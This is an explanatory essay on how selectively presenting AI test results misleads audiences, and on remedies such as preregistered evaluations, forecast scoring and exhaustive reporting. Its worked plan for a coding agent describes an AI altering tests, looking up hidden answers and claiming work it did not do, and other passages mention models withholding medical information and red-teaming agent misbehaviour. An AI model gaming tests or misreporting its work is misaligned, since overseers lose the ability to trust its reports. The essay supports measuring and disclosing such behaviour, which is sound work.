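No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have shown some people a full record of AI test results and others only a selected part of it, then compared their beliefs. Laboratory experiments on selection neglect have done this with numbers and coloured balls. Brodeur and colleagues came closest with AI, but they had no group that read both the good and the bad news. They can therefore show that their two texts moved readers' beliefs far apart, but not which group ended up further from the view that the full evidence would have produced. The texts also covered different technologies, so they weren't two selections from one record.

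It is important to separate two effects:

message effect = belief after the selected results − belief with no results

selection effect = belief after the selected results − belief after the full record

In the example of the invented developer, four of twelve tests gave alarming results. Suppose people who read nothing expect three alarming results in the next twelve tests, people who read the full record expect four, and people who read only three of the alarming results expect seven. The selected results raise expectations by four, which is the message effect. The full record would have raised them by one, so the selection effect is three. Most existing studies of AI messages measure the message effect, which for a given message is the same whether the campaigner distorted the record or summarised it fairly.

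An experiment could use twelve real results from a published set of tests and divide people at random into these groups:

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| No results | A description of the model |
| Full record | All twelve results |
| Alarming selection | Three alarming results |
| Reassuring selection | Three results in which the model behaved well |
| Vague warning | The alarming selection, with a note that other results exist |
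| Full disclosure | The alarming selection, with the filter and the denominator |

Researchers would mainly ask participants how many alarming results they expect in the next twelve tests of the same kind. They could run those tests and pay participants for accurate answers, to give them a reason to think about what was left out. They could then ask about extinction risk, expected dates, support for regulation and trust in the speaker, to see whether a distorted belief about one model affects these broader views.

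The full record is four times as long as a selection, so its readers may get bored or remember only the most vivid results. The researchers could keep reading times similar by adding neutral descriptions of the tests to the selections. They should also repeat the experiment with several records, including one in which most results are bad, because a reassuring selection can mislead people just as much as an alarming one.

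The experiment would need about 565 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, if answers about extinction risk have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Six groups would require about 3,400 people, fewer than the 4,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's third study. Long-term effects would be much harder to measure. If only a seventh of the difference remained after several months, detecting it would require nearly 28,000 people per group, so a follow-up after a week or two would be more realistic.

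At the end of the study, the researchers should show each participant the results they hadn't seen and ask the same questions again. This would be fair to them and would show whether people who had read a slanted selection end up with the same beliefs as those who saw everything from the start. If they don't, publishing the full record later would only partly undo the effect of the selection.

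## Whether choosing the evidence can be justified

Many people who select evidence about AI would say they are right to do so. Their best case has five premises:

1. Audiences have little time, so every message leaves something out.
2. The public underestimates the danger of advanced AI (or, in a company's version, its benefits).
3. A vivid example corrects that error better than a full record would.
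4. Other speakers are already selecting in the opposite direction.
5. Some results are dangerous to publish.

A speaker who shows only the results that push beliefs in the right direction can leave the public with more accurate beliefs than one who shows everything. If people expect no alarming results in twelve tests, and a slanted selection leads them to expect four, which is the true number, then the selection has made them better informed.

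### Little time and a mistaken public

Attention is scarce, and speakers who are candid about uncertainty can get less of it. In *Apocalypse now*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller online presence. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists, so non-scientists probably made a disproportionate share of the forecasts that people see most.

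A lack of space forces a speaker to leave things out, but it doesn't determine which things. A summary of all the results, such as "Four of our twelve tests gave cause for concern", is much shorter than any transcript.

It is also hard to establish that the public underestimates the danger. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* argues for a mass movement to slow AI development and cites a Rethink Priorities survey in which 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI. Yet in Rethink Priorities' research, the median American gave a 15% chance of extinction, three times AI researchers' median on a similar question. A speaker can make the public look complacent or alarmed by choosing which answer to quote. If people already think the risk is 15% and still don't worry, showing them a more frightening transcript may be an attempt to correct a mistake they aren't making.

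Wilson also ran a pilot study of short warnings. A hundred Americans, 20 of them Wilson's friends and relatives, each read one of four pieces, and 79% said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. Participants spent about three minutes on the whole survey. The study had no control group, and asking people whether a warning has worried them invites them to say yes. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences between the pieces could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

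The pilot measured whether concern rose but did not measure whether it ended up at the right level. To correct an error, a speaker has to know roughly how large it is and stop once it is corrected.

### Does mentioning the other side weaken a message?

Speakers may leave out contrary evidence because they think it would make them less persuasive. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviews research on this choice and 29 others. Across 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, the average difference in persuasiveness was practically zero (a correlation of −0.002). A new comparison could plausibly favour either kind, with a correlation anywhere from −0.277 to 0.273.

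That average combines two-sided messages that answer the objections they raise with ones that only mention them. Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis and O'Keefe's 1999 one, which supplied the 107 comparisons, analyzed the two kinds separately. Messages that answered objections were more persuasive than one-sided messages, and messages that only mentioned them were less persuasive. O'Keefe found this pattern outside advertising, and there answering objections also made messages more credible. In advertising, answering them made no clear difference, though few studies had tested it. The pattern fits AI Impacts' informal poll, in which a list of counterarguments seemed to lower people's estimates of the risk.

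A campaigner can report that a model passed five safety tests and explain why those tests were too easy to settle whether it is safe. This may persuade people better than leaving the results out. But a campaigner can still mislead people by answering weak objections and omitting strong ones.

Vivid messages did better than dull ones on average (0.150), but the range predicted for a new study included negative values. Providing more evidence had a larger advantage (0.225) and was one of only two choices out of 30 whose whole range was positive. This suggests that a speaker has little to gain from relying on a single striking example, but it doesn't show that including contrary results helps, because the extra evidence in such studies presumably supported the message.

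### Opposed advocates

If other people are selecting evidence in the opposite direction, perhaps the two selections cancel out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) worked out when competition between interested parties reveals the truth, assuming the parties can withhold information but can't fake it.

Suppose that a model's true safety score is 4 out of 10. The developer wants the public to think the score is high, a campaigner wants the public to think it is low, and both know the score and can prove it. The campaigner will publish the proof if the public believes the score is 6, and the developer will publish it if the public believes the score is 2. Neither has a reason to publish once the public believes the score is 4, so even a gullible public arrives at the truth. Gentzkow and Kamenica state the general condition for this result, which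 is that somebody wants the truth known, whatever it is.

Milgrom and Roberts found that, without such opposed interests, competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed audience. Two developers whose models share a weakness can compete fiercely without either mentioning it. A sophisticated and well-informed audience may not need competition, because it can draw the right conclusion from silence, as in the unravelling argument.

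Public argument about AI often doesn't meet the condition because only the developer knows the results. If the campaigner can't prove that the score is 4, the developer will still correct any belief below 4, but a belief of 6 or 9 will go uncorrected, so the remaining errors all favor the developer. The condition can also fail because sellers and campaigners may both be happy for the public to overestimate a model.

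### A propagandist with only real results

The propagandist in the simulations by Weatherall and colleagues is a harder case, because no single result settles the question. The choice is between two courses of action, such as an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better. The propagandist sends policy makers who already doubt the new treatment every genuine result in which it worked less than half the time.

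The propagandist's advantage can be calculated. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time and 20 scientists each test it on ten patients per round. In this model, a study's weight depends only on its successes minus its failures. The average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a margin of +1. About 26% of studies have fewer than five successes, and these average about 3.5 successes and 6.5 failures, a margin of −3. Twenty scientists produce about five such studies per round, with a combined margin of about −16.

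A policy maker who hears directly from 15 of the 20 scientists therefore receives +15 from them and −16 from the propagandist, and on average drifts towards the false belief. It takes 16 scientists to reverse this drift. This assumes, as Weatherall and colleagues do in their main version, that policy makers count a study twice if it reaches them by both routes. If they notice the duplicates, nine scientists are enough.

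Larger studies are a better defence against selective presentation than more studies. With 100 patients in each study, about 13% of studies would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand would. Adding small studies often helps the propagandist, because the number of misleading results keeps growing while policy makers can listen to only so many scientists. A developer or campaigner who can choose from hundreds of short test runs has a similar advantage.

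Balanced coverage is a weak remedy. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round, policy makers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random.

The two models differ because Milgrom and Roberts's campaigner can end the argument by proving the score, whereas nobody answers the propagandist with a full count. An opponent who could show that only a quarter of all the studies favoured the old treatment would expose the selection at once. An opposing selection can't do this. If a campaigner shows three alarming results and the developer shows three good ones, a reader of both sees that half the results shown are alarming, whether the full record of twelve contains three alarming results or nine. Selection by others is therefore a good reason to publish the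 total rather than a selection of one's own.

### When the date passes

Citing an unusually early forecast can reduce trust in the speaker later. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good or bad, and the forecaster says flatly that AI will match human experts by the end of 2027. If a good forecaster's flat predictions come true 90% of the time and a bad one's 10% of the time, a failed prediction lowers the listener's confidence that the forecaster is good from 50% to 10%.

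Suppose the forecaster had instead given a 20% chance. If a good forecaster's 20% predictions come true 20% of the time, and a bad one's still come true 10% of the time, a failed prediction lowers the listener's confidence that the forecaster is good only from 50% to 47%. A campaigner who quotes the year without the probability makes the 20% forecast look like a firm prediction, and may damage the reputation of a forecaster who made no mistake.

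Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse dating back to 1970. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (Michie, 2021) reports that 48 had expired by the end of 2020, all of them wrong, and that many had been stated with no uncertainty about the date. This record is weaker evidence against such predictions than it seems, because nobody would be alive to compile it if one of the most extreme had come true. But people who have seen several confidently predicted deadlines pass may reasonably ignore the next one.

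News coverage can also create a deadline. Nisbet (2019) describes how journalists emphasise the worst scenarios. After a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, a Washington Post headline said the world had "just over a decade" to get climate change under control. Some readers will have taken that as a prediction about 2030.

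Forecasting an early date can also have the wrong effect immediately. An investor who believes that very powerful AI is three years away, but not that it is dangerous, has a reason to put more money into building it.

### Climate's worst case

Climate scientists have argued for decades about selecting which evidence to present. One of them, Stephen Schneider, described a "double ethical bind" in a 1989 interview. He said that scientists owe the public all their doubts and caveats, but also want to prevent disaster. That requires media coverage, and to get it they have to "offer up scary scenarios" and play down their doubts. He said that each scientist must find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both."

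Critics, including the economist Julian Simon in *Resources and Population* (1996), often quoted the passage without its last sentence. According to Schneider, the article as first printed also attributed to him a sentence about "stretching the truth" that he had never said. He replied that he had been deploring the demands of soundbite journalism. He said he told scientists to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up short pieces with longer ones that contain the caveats.

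The full quotation is much more defensible than the shortened one, but it still leaves each speaker to decide the balance between being effective and being honest. It expresses a hope of being both, but gives no rule for when the two conflict. His practical advice, to back up an editorial with a book, is better. Few readers of the editorial will look up the book, but critics and journalists can, which makes it riskier for the author to exaggerate. Simon objected that he knew of no evidence that false warnings of doom do more good than harm.

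The dispute over a scenario called RCP8.5 shows how a true result can be given a misleading label. Researchers published it in 2011 as one of four paths for greenhouse-gas emissions for use in climate models. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that it was at around the 90th percentile of the scenarios without new climate policy. Many people nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", meaning where the world was heading. It implied about 4.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with an average of about 3.5°C for scenarios without new policy.

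In *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, Pielke (2026) quotes two prominent scientists who wrote in 2021 that describing RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway "remains 100% accurate". In a sense they were right, since it was one possible path without climate policy, but the description misled readers who took it for the expected one. Hausfather has called this "a reasonable criticism", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

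Leaving out the worst case would also be selective. Mann (2020) objected in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* that lower projections ignored ways in which warming releases more carbon, and that more than 4°C was very difficult to rule out. Hausfather and colleagues have since included uncertainty about those feedbacks, and give about a 2% chance of at least 4°C by 2100 under a scenario based on current policies. Nobody should call warming that unlikely the expected outcome, but it still matters to someone planning a sea wall.

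In April 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the next generation of scenarios, said that the highest emission levels "have become implausible". According to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*, President Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". The designers of the scenario he attacked had never offered it as a forecast, and the passage he used adds that many low-emission paths no longer fit recent trends either. The label made it easier for him to attack climate science, though he might have done so anyway.

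People who use the extreme baseline to raise the alarm also give others a way to exaggerate governments' progress later. The world has cut expected warming by 1.7°C when measured from RCP8.5, but by 0.7°C when measured from the average scenario without new policy.

### Dangerous results

Some AI results should stay private. For example, a developer that tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen shouldn't publish the prompts and answers. But it can usually say that it ran the test, what threshold it had set and whether the model crossed it. The danger comes from the details, so it seldom justifies hiding that a result exists.

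The distinction matters because results that are dangerous to publish are mostly alarming, while refusals and blunders are usually safe to publish. Suppose that two of the invented developer's four alarming results are too dangerous to describe. If the developer silently omits them, readers see two alarming results out of ten. If it says that it withheld two of twelve results for security reasons, readers can infer that four were probably alarming.

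Occasionally, even revealing that a result exists is dangerous. If a developer announces that its model has found a way into widely used software, attackers may start looking for the flaw before anyone has repaired it. This justifies delaying the announcement until the flaw is repaired and telling an outside auditor in the meantime, but not withholding the result permanently.

### When selection does not mislead

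Selecting evidence need not mislead if the speaker states how it was selected, says how many items it was selected from, and leaves out nothing that would change the conclusion. Van Vuuren and colleagues clearly state how they selected the new climate scenarios. They asked for a top scenario "as high as plausible" and a bottom one "as low as plausible", and they say they expect both to be less likely than those in between.

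Disclosing how the evidence was chosen, and how much there was to choose from, lets a careful reader correct for the selection, but experiments on selection neglect suggest that many readers won't. The conclusion therefore has to hold up even for readers who ignore those disclosures. Speakers are poor judges of whether it does, because they already believe it, so they should show the full record to someone who disagrees with them and ask what their selection leaves out.

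Whether an omission matters also depends on how much the speaker claims. A speaker can show that a behavior occurs with one example, but needs a count to support a claim about how often it occurs. The hypothetical campaigner could honestly write, "Four of the twelve tests were alarming, and this was the worst", and then print the transcript.

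## Preregistering evaluations and forecasts

People who decide what to report before they see any results can't base that decision on the results. Preregistration puts the decision on record. A typical plan states the hypothesis, what the researchers will measure, how much data they will collect, which data they will exclude, how they will analyse the rest, and what result would count as success.

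A preregistered plan doesn't make an easy test harder. Researchers can still explore their data if they label the findings as exploratory, and they can depart from the plan if they say so. The plan also doesn't stop a journalist or campaigner from later quoting a single figure from the study.

A registered plan is a weaker commitment than a registered report. Researchers post the plan on a public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) without needing anyone's approval, and they may never publish the study. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before any data exist and promises to publish the study whatever the results. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal Cortex launched this format in 2013, more than 300 journals have adopted it, and later changes to the plan must be minor and need an editor's approval.

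A decision threshold set in advance links a result to an action, as in "we will not release the model if it cheats in more than 2% of runs". If a company sets a threshold without an evaluation plan, it can vary the prompts and the number of attempts until the score falls on the side of the threshold it prefers.

### Heart trials and psychology papers

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

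Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, about half of these trials could have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate.

However, the trials all began registering at about the same time, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that the later trials used tougher control treatments, since 60% of the early trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. They take more seriously the possibility that ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment would add less benefit.

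The trials' main outcomes had also changed. In Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 early trials had a main outcome such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the 25 later ones. But this can't explain the whole fall in successes, because they still dropped from seven of 14 to one of 21 among trials whose main outcome was deaths, heart attacks or similar events. Registration probably contributed, but these data can't show how much, and the paper makes no causal claim.

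Registered reports show a similar gap. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% figure is too high to be believable because, as Scheel points out in an earlier talk, *Positive result rates in psychology*, it conflicts with the field's notoriously low statistical power. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting an effect would succeed only 80% of the time. Some of the gap probably reflects different hypotheses, though, since researchers may choose registered reports to test risky ideas or to repeat experiments they doubt.

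The evidence for ordinary preregistration is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but their share of positive results was no lower and their effects were no smaller. One possible reason is that journals could still reject disappointing studies after seeing the results. Another is that researchers often depart from their plans.

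### Plans that nobody checks

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against its original plan. Of the 67 trials, 58 had undisclosed discrepancies. The articles correctly reported only 76% of the planned main outcomes, and added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial that were not labelled as new. All five journals had endorsed rules against this. The researchers sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, but the journals published only 23, and two journals rejected every letter.

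Preregistered studies in psychology also often depart from their plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) found that only two of 27 preregistered studies followed their plans completely, and nine disclosed none of their departures. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, an audit of sports science, cites an analysis of 459 psychology studies in which 52% omitted planned hypotheses and 57% added new ones. It also cites a study of 201 preregistered articles in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the plan.

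Researchers may depart from a registered plan for reasons other than improving the results, such as broken equipment that forces them to drop a measure. But readers can't judge the reason for a change they don't know about. Checking for changes also takes time. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours per trial. A registered plan is therefore most useful when someone other than its author is responsible for comparing it with the report.

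### Preregistration in AI research

*Reproducibility* (2025) argued that AI conferences and journals should require preregistration. They did not require it at the time, even though AI researchers are unusually free to repeat experiments until they get the result they want, because another attempt may take seconds and cost pennies.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much a researcher's choices can change an experiment's result. The experiment tested for anchoring, the tendency to make estimates closer to a number one has just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, producing 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed stronger anchoring than people usually do, some showed none, and some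 showed the reverse, and a researcher could honestly report any of these results.

Vaccaro's template for AI experiments calls for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the rules for handling refusals, and the number of prompts and models the researchers tried during piloting. The number of prompts matters because researchers who tried fifteen may have kept the one that gave the expected answer.

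*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to an AI model. They include registering the full protocol, reporting whether the researchers followed it, choosing a single main outcome that matches the deployment decision, and setting stopping rules in advance. If researchers change a measure midway, they should report the results using both the original and the new measure. The guidelines don't cover benchmarks, but most of these rules are easy to apply to tests of a model alone. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

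Under the registered plan for *Before the Choice* (2026), the study would succeed only if a probe, which reads information from a model's internal activity, beat all four comparison methods. The probe clearly beat only one, so the study reported failure and skipped the follow-up tests that depended on success. Researchers who could choose their comparison afterwards might have reported only that win. For *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the researchers registered 13 predictions, scored the test data once, and found that nine came out as specified.

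*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models withhold medical information from patients that they give to doctors, but it departed from its preregistered plan. The plan ruled out using pilot data, yet 540 of the 785 detailed scores came from a pilot. Only 245 of the 3,600 responses in the main run received detailed scores. Gringras discloses this, and a second AI judge found a smaller gap in the same direction. The results did not support a registered prediction that the gap would grow with a model's safety training, though only five models were available to test it.

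The plan did settle one important choice, which was how to handle blank responses. GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions. Giving those blanks the worst possible score made the model look more helpful to patients than to doctors. The plan required excluding them, which reversed the result.

For *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026), researchers registered their main hypotheses publicly but recorded 12 further predictions only in an internal document. Eight of the 12 were supported, but outsiders have to trust that the document was written before the results were known. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports that pilot data had already shown the direction of the results for two of its hypotheses, which makes those predictions less impressive.

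These papers report failed predictions and departures from their plans, which is encouraging. But they are a selected group, because a team that abandons a registered study after a bad result may never write a paper. No company's decision to release a model depended on any of these studies.

### A plan for one model test

Suppose a developer wants to sell a new model as a coding agent that works without supervision, and worries that it will cheat. Before testing, the developer could register this plan:

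| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The model cheats in fewer than 2% of runs. |
| Main outcome | The number of runs in which the model alters the tests, looks up hidden answers or claims work it didn't do. Two outside reviewers judge every run, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Tasks | 600 listed coding tasks that the developer hasn't used in training or pilots. A programmer has confirmed that each can be solved honestly. |
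| Model version | The exact version intended for release, with its normal safeguards. |
| Setup | The attached prompts, tools, time limit and reasoning setting. |
| Pilot history | Three prompts tried on 40 other tasks, with the results attached. |
| Number of runs | One per task, with no early stopping. |
| Exclusions | Only runs in which the testing software crashes. The developer repeats these until they finish and reports how many there were. Refusals and blank answers stay in. |
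| Validity check | The reviewers must first catch at least 45 of 50 planted examples of cheating. Otherwise the developer reports the test as uninterpretable and does not release the model on the strength of it. |
| Release decision | 0–6 cheating runs: release for unsupervised use. 7–29: release only with a person approving every code change. 30 or more: no release. |
| Publication | The count, the exclusions and any departures from the plan, within 30 days of the last run, even if the developer cancels the release or the test. |

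The cut-off of six comes from the binomial distribution. A model that cheats in 2% of runs would have a 4.4% chance of cheating in six or fewer of 600 runs. One that cheats in 0.5% of runs would pass 97% of the time, and one that cheats in 1% would pass 61% of the time. Some acceptable models would therefore fail, and the developer could reduce that risk by using more tasks. Under this rule, the developer has to show that cheating is rare and isn't rewarded for running a test too small to detect it.

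The validity check borrows from *Qistas* (2026), a registered protocol for testing whether models are fair. Under that protocol, one part of the results is uninterpretable if a model gets fewer than 80% of a set of clear-cut questions right. The entire test is also run twice, and a finding counts only if it appears both times. Repeating the test protects against luck in the model's answers, but not against a badly chosen set of questions.

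### A plan for forecasts

A forecasting plan needs a fixed list of questions, a rule for settling each one and a scoring rule. The most common scoring rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but announces p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters can expect the best score when they report the probability they believe.

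In this example, a forecaster registers four questions with a deadline of 31 December 2027. The forecasts and outcomes are invented.

| Question | How to settle it | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR report a 50% time horizon above 200 hours? | METR's published central estimate; no estimate counts as "no" | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Will a model score at least 95% on ARC-AGI-3? | ARC Prize's own result on the standard setup | 70% | No | 0.49 |
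| Will OpenAI's annualised revenue pass $150 billion? | A company statement, excluding partners' share of sales | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Will US unemployment exceed 6% in any month? | The government's first published figure | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The errors add up to 0.5425, so the Brier score is 0.136. Quietly dropping the ARC-AGI-3 question would improve the score to 0.018, so the plan must also commit the forecaster to publishing every question's result. The plan should name an outsider to settle disputes. A forecaster who changes their mind can add a new dated forecast, but the old one still counts.

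People's scores can be compared only if they answered the same questions, since anyone can do well on easy ones. A sceptic and a person who expects rapid progress could each write half the questions, to stop one side from choosing convenient ones.

The Brier score is little help in judging forecasts of very rare disasters. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecast of 0.1% will on average score less than 0.0001 worse than a forecast of 1%. A good record of forecasting revenue and benchmark results also doesn't prove that someone is good at estimating the risk of extinction.

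### Objections

Registration can be quick, although AI developers may say that models change faster than anyone can write plans. The researchers saved their hypotheses and analysis code for *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) under a fixed version label before opening the test data. This takes minutes once the code exists, but it will convince outsiders only if someone else can confirm the date. A plan can also include rules for foreseeable changes, such as Vaccaro's example of switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%.

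Developers can keep the test fixed while the model changes. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, fixed its test cases and scoring, limited the number of changes to the system, and kept every failed attempt. Once the researchers had seen the test cases, they could no longer use those cases as independent evidence for a later version. A developer could likewise reuse the coding plan above for each new model, with fresh tasks.

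Red-teaming seems harder to preregister because nobody knows in advance what the testers will find. Testers can search for unexpected behaviour under preregistration, and a transcript they didn't anticipate still shows that the behaviour can occur. They can register how long they will search and commit to counting their attempts, then measure how common the behaviour is in a second set of runs.

The second stage matters because the worst result found in a search tends to overstate the true rate of bad behaviour. Suppose testers run 200 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a 10% chance of causing bad behaviour on each run. The worst-looking prompt will usually show bad behaviour in at least four of its ten runs. If the testers publish a rate of 40% for that prompt, they overstate the true rate fourfold. A few hundred new runs of the same prompt would give a figure of about 10%.

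Dishonest researchers can run the experiment first and register it afterwards, or file many plans and publish only the one that worked. If a developer ran the coding test above under ten separate plans, a model that cheats in 2% of runs would have about a 36% chance of passing at least once. Vaccaro accepts that researchers can lie about their pilots, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. Lying would be riskier still if developers had to file every plan under their own name in a registry that makes all plans public after a set date, because anyone could then count the plans that never led to a report. An auditor with access to the developer's computing logs could check for tests run before registration.

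Preregistration is more useful when outsiders can't rerun a test, as with the tests on an unreleased model that inform the decision to release it. It is less useful when outsiders can easily rerun an experiment with other prompts and models, because they will soon find out if the result is fragile. Some researchers go further and think the low cost of AI experiments makes preregistration pointless. Vaccaro quotes economists who write that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be".

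## Reporting every result

A registered plan commits a developer to reporting one test. Under exhaustive reporting, the developer defines a set of tests and publishes every result, favourable or not. Gray Swan has promised to do this for its tracker of misbehaving agents, and a developer could do the same for its pre-release tests.

The value of the promise depends on how the developer defines the set. In the invented case, the twelve tests might be all those run on the release version, while thirty more run on earlier versions go unreported. The developer also has to say whether pilots, crashed runs and repeats count. If it ran the monitoring test three times and listed only the last attempt, it could still say that it had reported all twelve tests.

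A reader who sees twelve results can't tell whether there was a thirteenth. It would help if the testing software numbered every test when it started, because a report that listed tests 1 to 9 and 11 to 13 would then have an obvious gap. Someone outside the company would still need to check the software's log, because the developer could run a potentially embarrassing test on another machine.

Reporting every result stops a developer from selecting which results to publish, but the developer still chooses which tests to run. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) give an example in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, from OpenAI's report on its model o3. OpenAI used a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, in a version where each question has a single right answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, the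 organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to find all the right answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI hid nothing, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out. But even a complete report of results on the easier version would have left readers with the wrong impression.

### How much developers report now

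*Evaluation Cards* audited its record of published test results in June 2026. It divided the record into 50,461 entries, each covering one model, one part of a benchmark and one scoring rule. Of these entries, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test. The details usually missing were the limit on the length of the model's answers (95.6% of entries) and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are (93.9%).

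These gaps are in the descriptions of published results, so 96.5% is not a rate of selective presentation. Many probably have an innocent explanation, since some of the data came from leaderboards, which often list scores without settings. But the gaps make selection hard to detect. A developer that tried ten temperatures and reported the best score would leave the same record as one that tried a single temperature. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both developers and outsiders had published results, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

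The audit also found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers can seldom compare two independent measurements. That party was usually someone other than the model's developer, since developer-only reporting was uncommon even for agentic benchmarks, where it was most frequent.

Where different parties' scores can be compared, a writer can choose between two headline figures. The scores diverged by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 7.2% of the pairs with several sources, and in 51.9% of the 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported on the same metric. The second figure is probably the better guide to how often two measurements disagree, because it excludes pairs with nothing comparable in them, but it covers only a tiny part of the record.

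An audit of published results can't count the safety tests that a company runs privately and doesn't publish, which are the ones readers would most like to see counted. So although developer-only reporting was especially rare for safety benchmarks, that doesn't show that outsiders check safety thoroughly.

### 31 releases out of 857

The research firm SemiAnalysis instead started from a list of models and looked for safety results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the firm reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of the models, but only nine had results published at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813, which leaves 13 with some disclosure but no result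 for the specific model.

This comes much closer to measuring what is missing, because the denominator is the number of releases, not published results. It still can't distinguish companies that ran no tests from companies that kept the results private. The count also gives a minor variant as much weight as a flagship, and it includes models from 2021, when few developers published safety tests. The share for major models released in 2026 could be considerably higher.

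The data can't support the comparison implied by the headline. No like-for-like count of American or European releases appears to have been published by early December 2026, so nobody knows whether 3.6% is unusually low. Grades from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, suggest that poor disclosure isn't confined to China. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in what xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud disclosed about their risk assessments. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to one company each from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral). The grades cover governance and research as well as disclosure, so they can't replace a count.

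### Fixed batteries and shared databases

One way to stop developers from picking their best benchmarks is to run the same tests on every model. Stanford researchers launched HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in 2022 to do this. They calculated that developers had previously tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and they raised the figure to 96%. With so few gaps, a missing result is easy to notice, and developers can't leave out the scenarios where their models did badly.

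However, HELM's organisers choose the tests, and Wohnig and colleagues object that the tests don't change between releases, so developers can train on them. The organisers can also test only the models they can access, which excludes the unreleased version on which a company bases its decision to launch.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared database that accepts results from anyone. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. (*Evaluation Cards* draws on this database, so the two projects' counts overlap.) Contributors can't alter an accepted record. They can only add a visible correction or retraction, and conflicting results stay side by side. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge benchmark, because two teams used different testing software. A company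 that kept only one of those records could choose which score the public saw.

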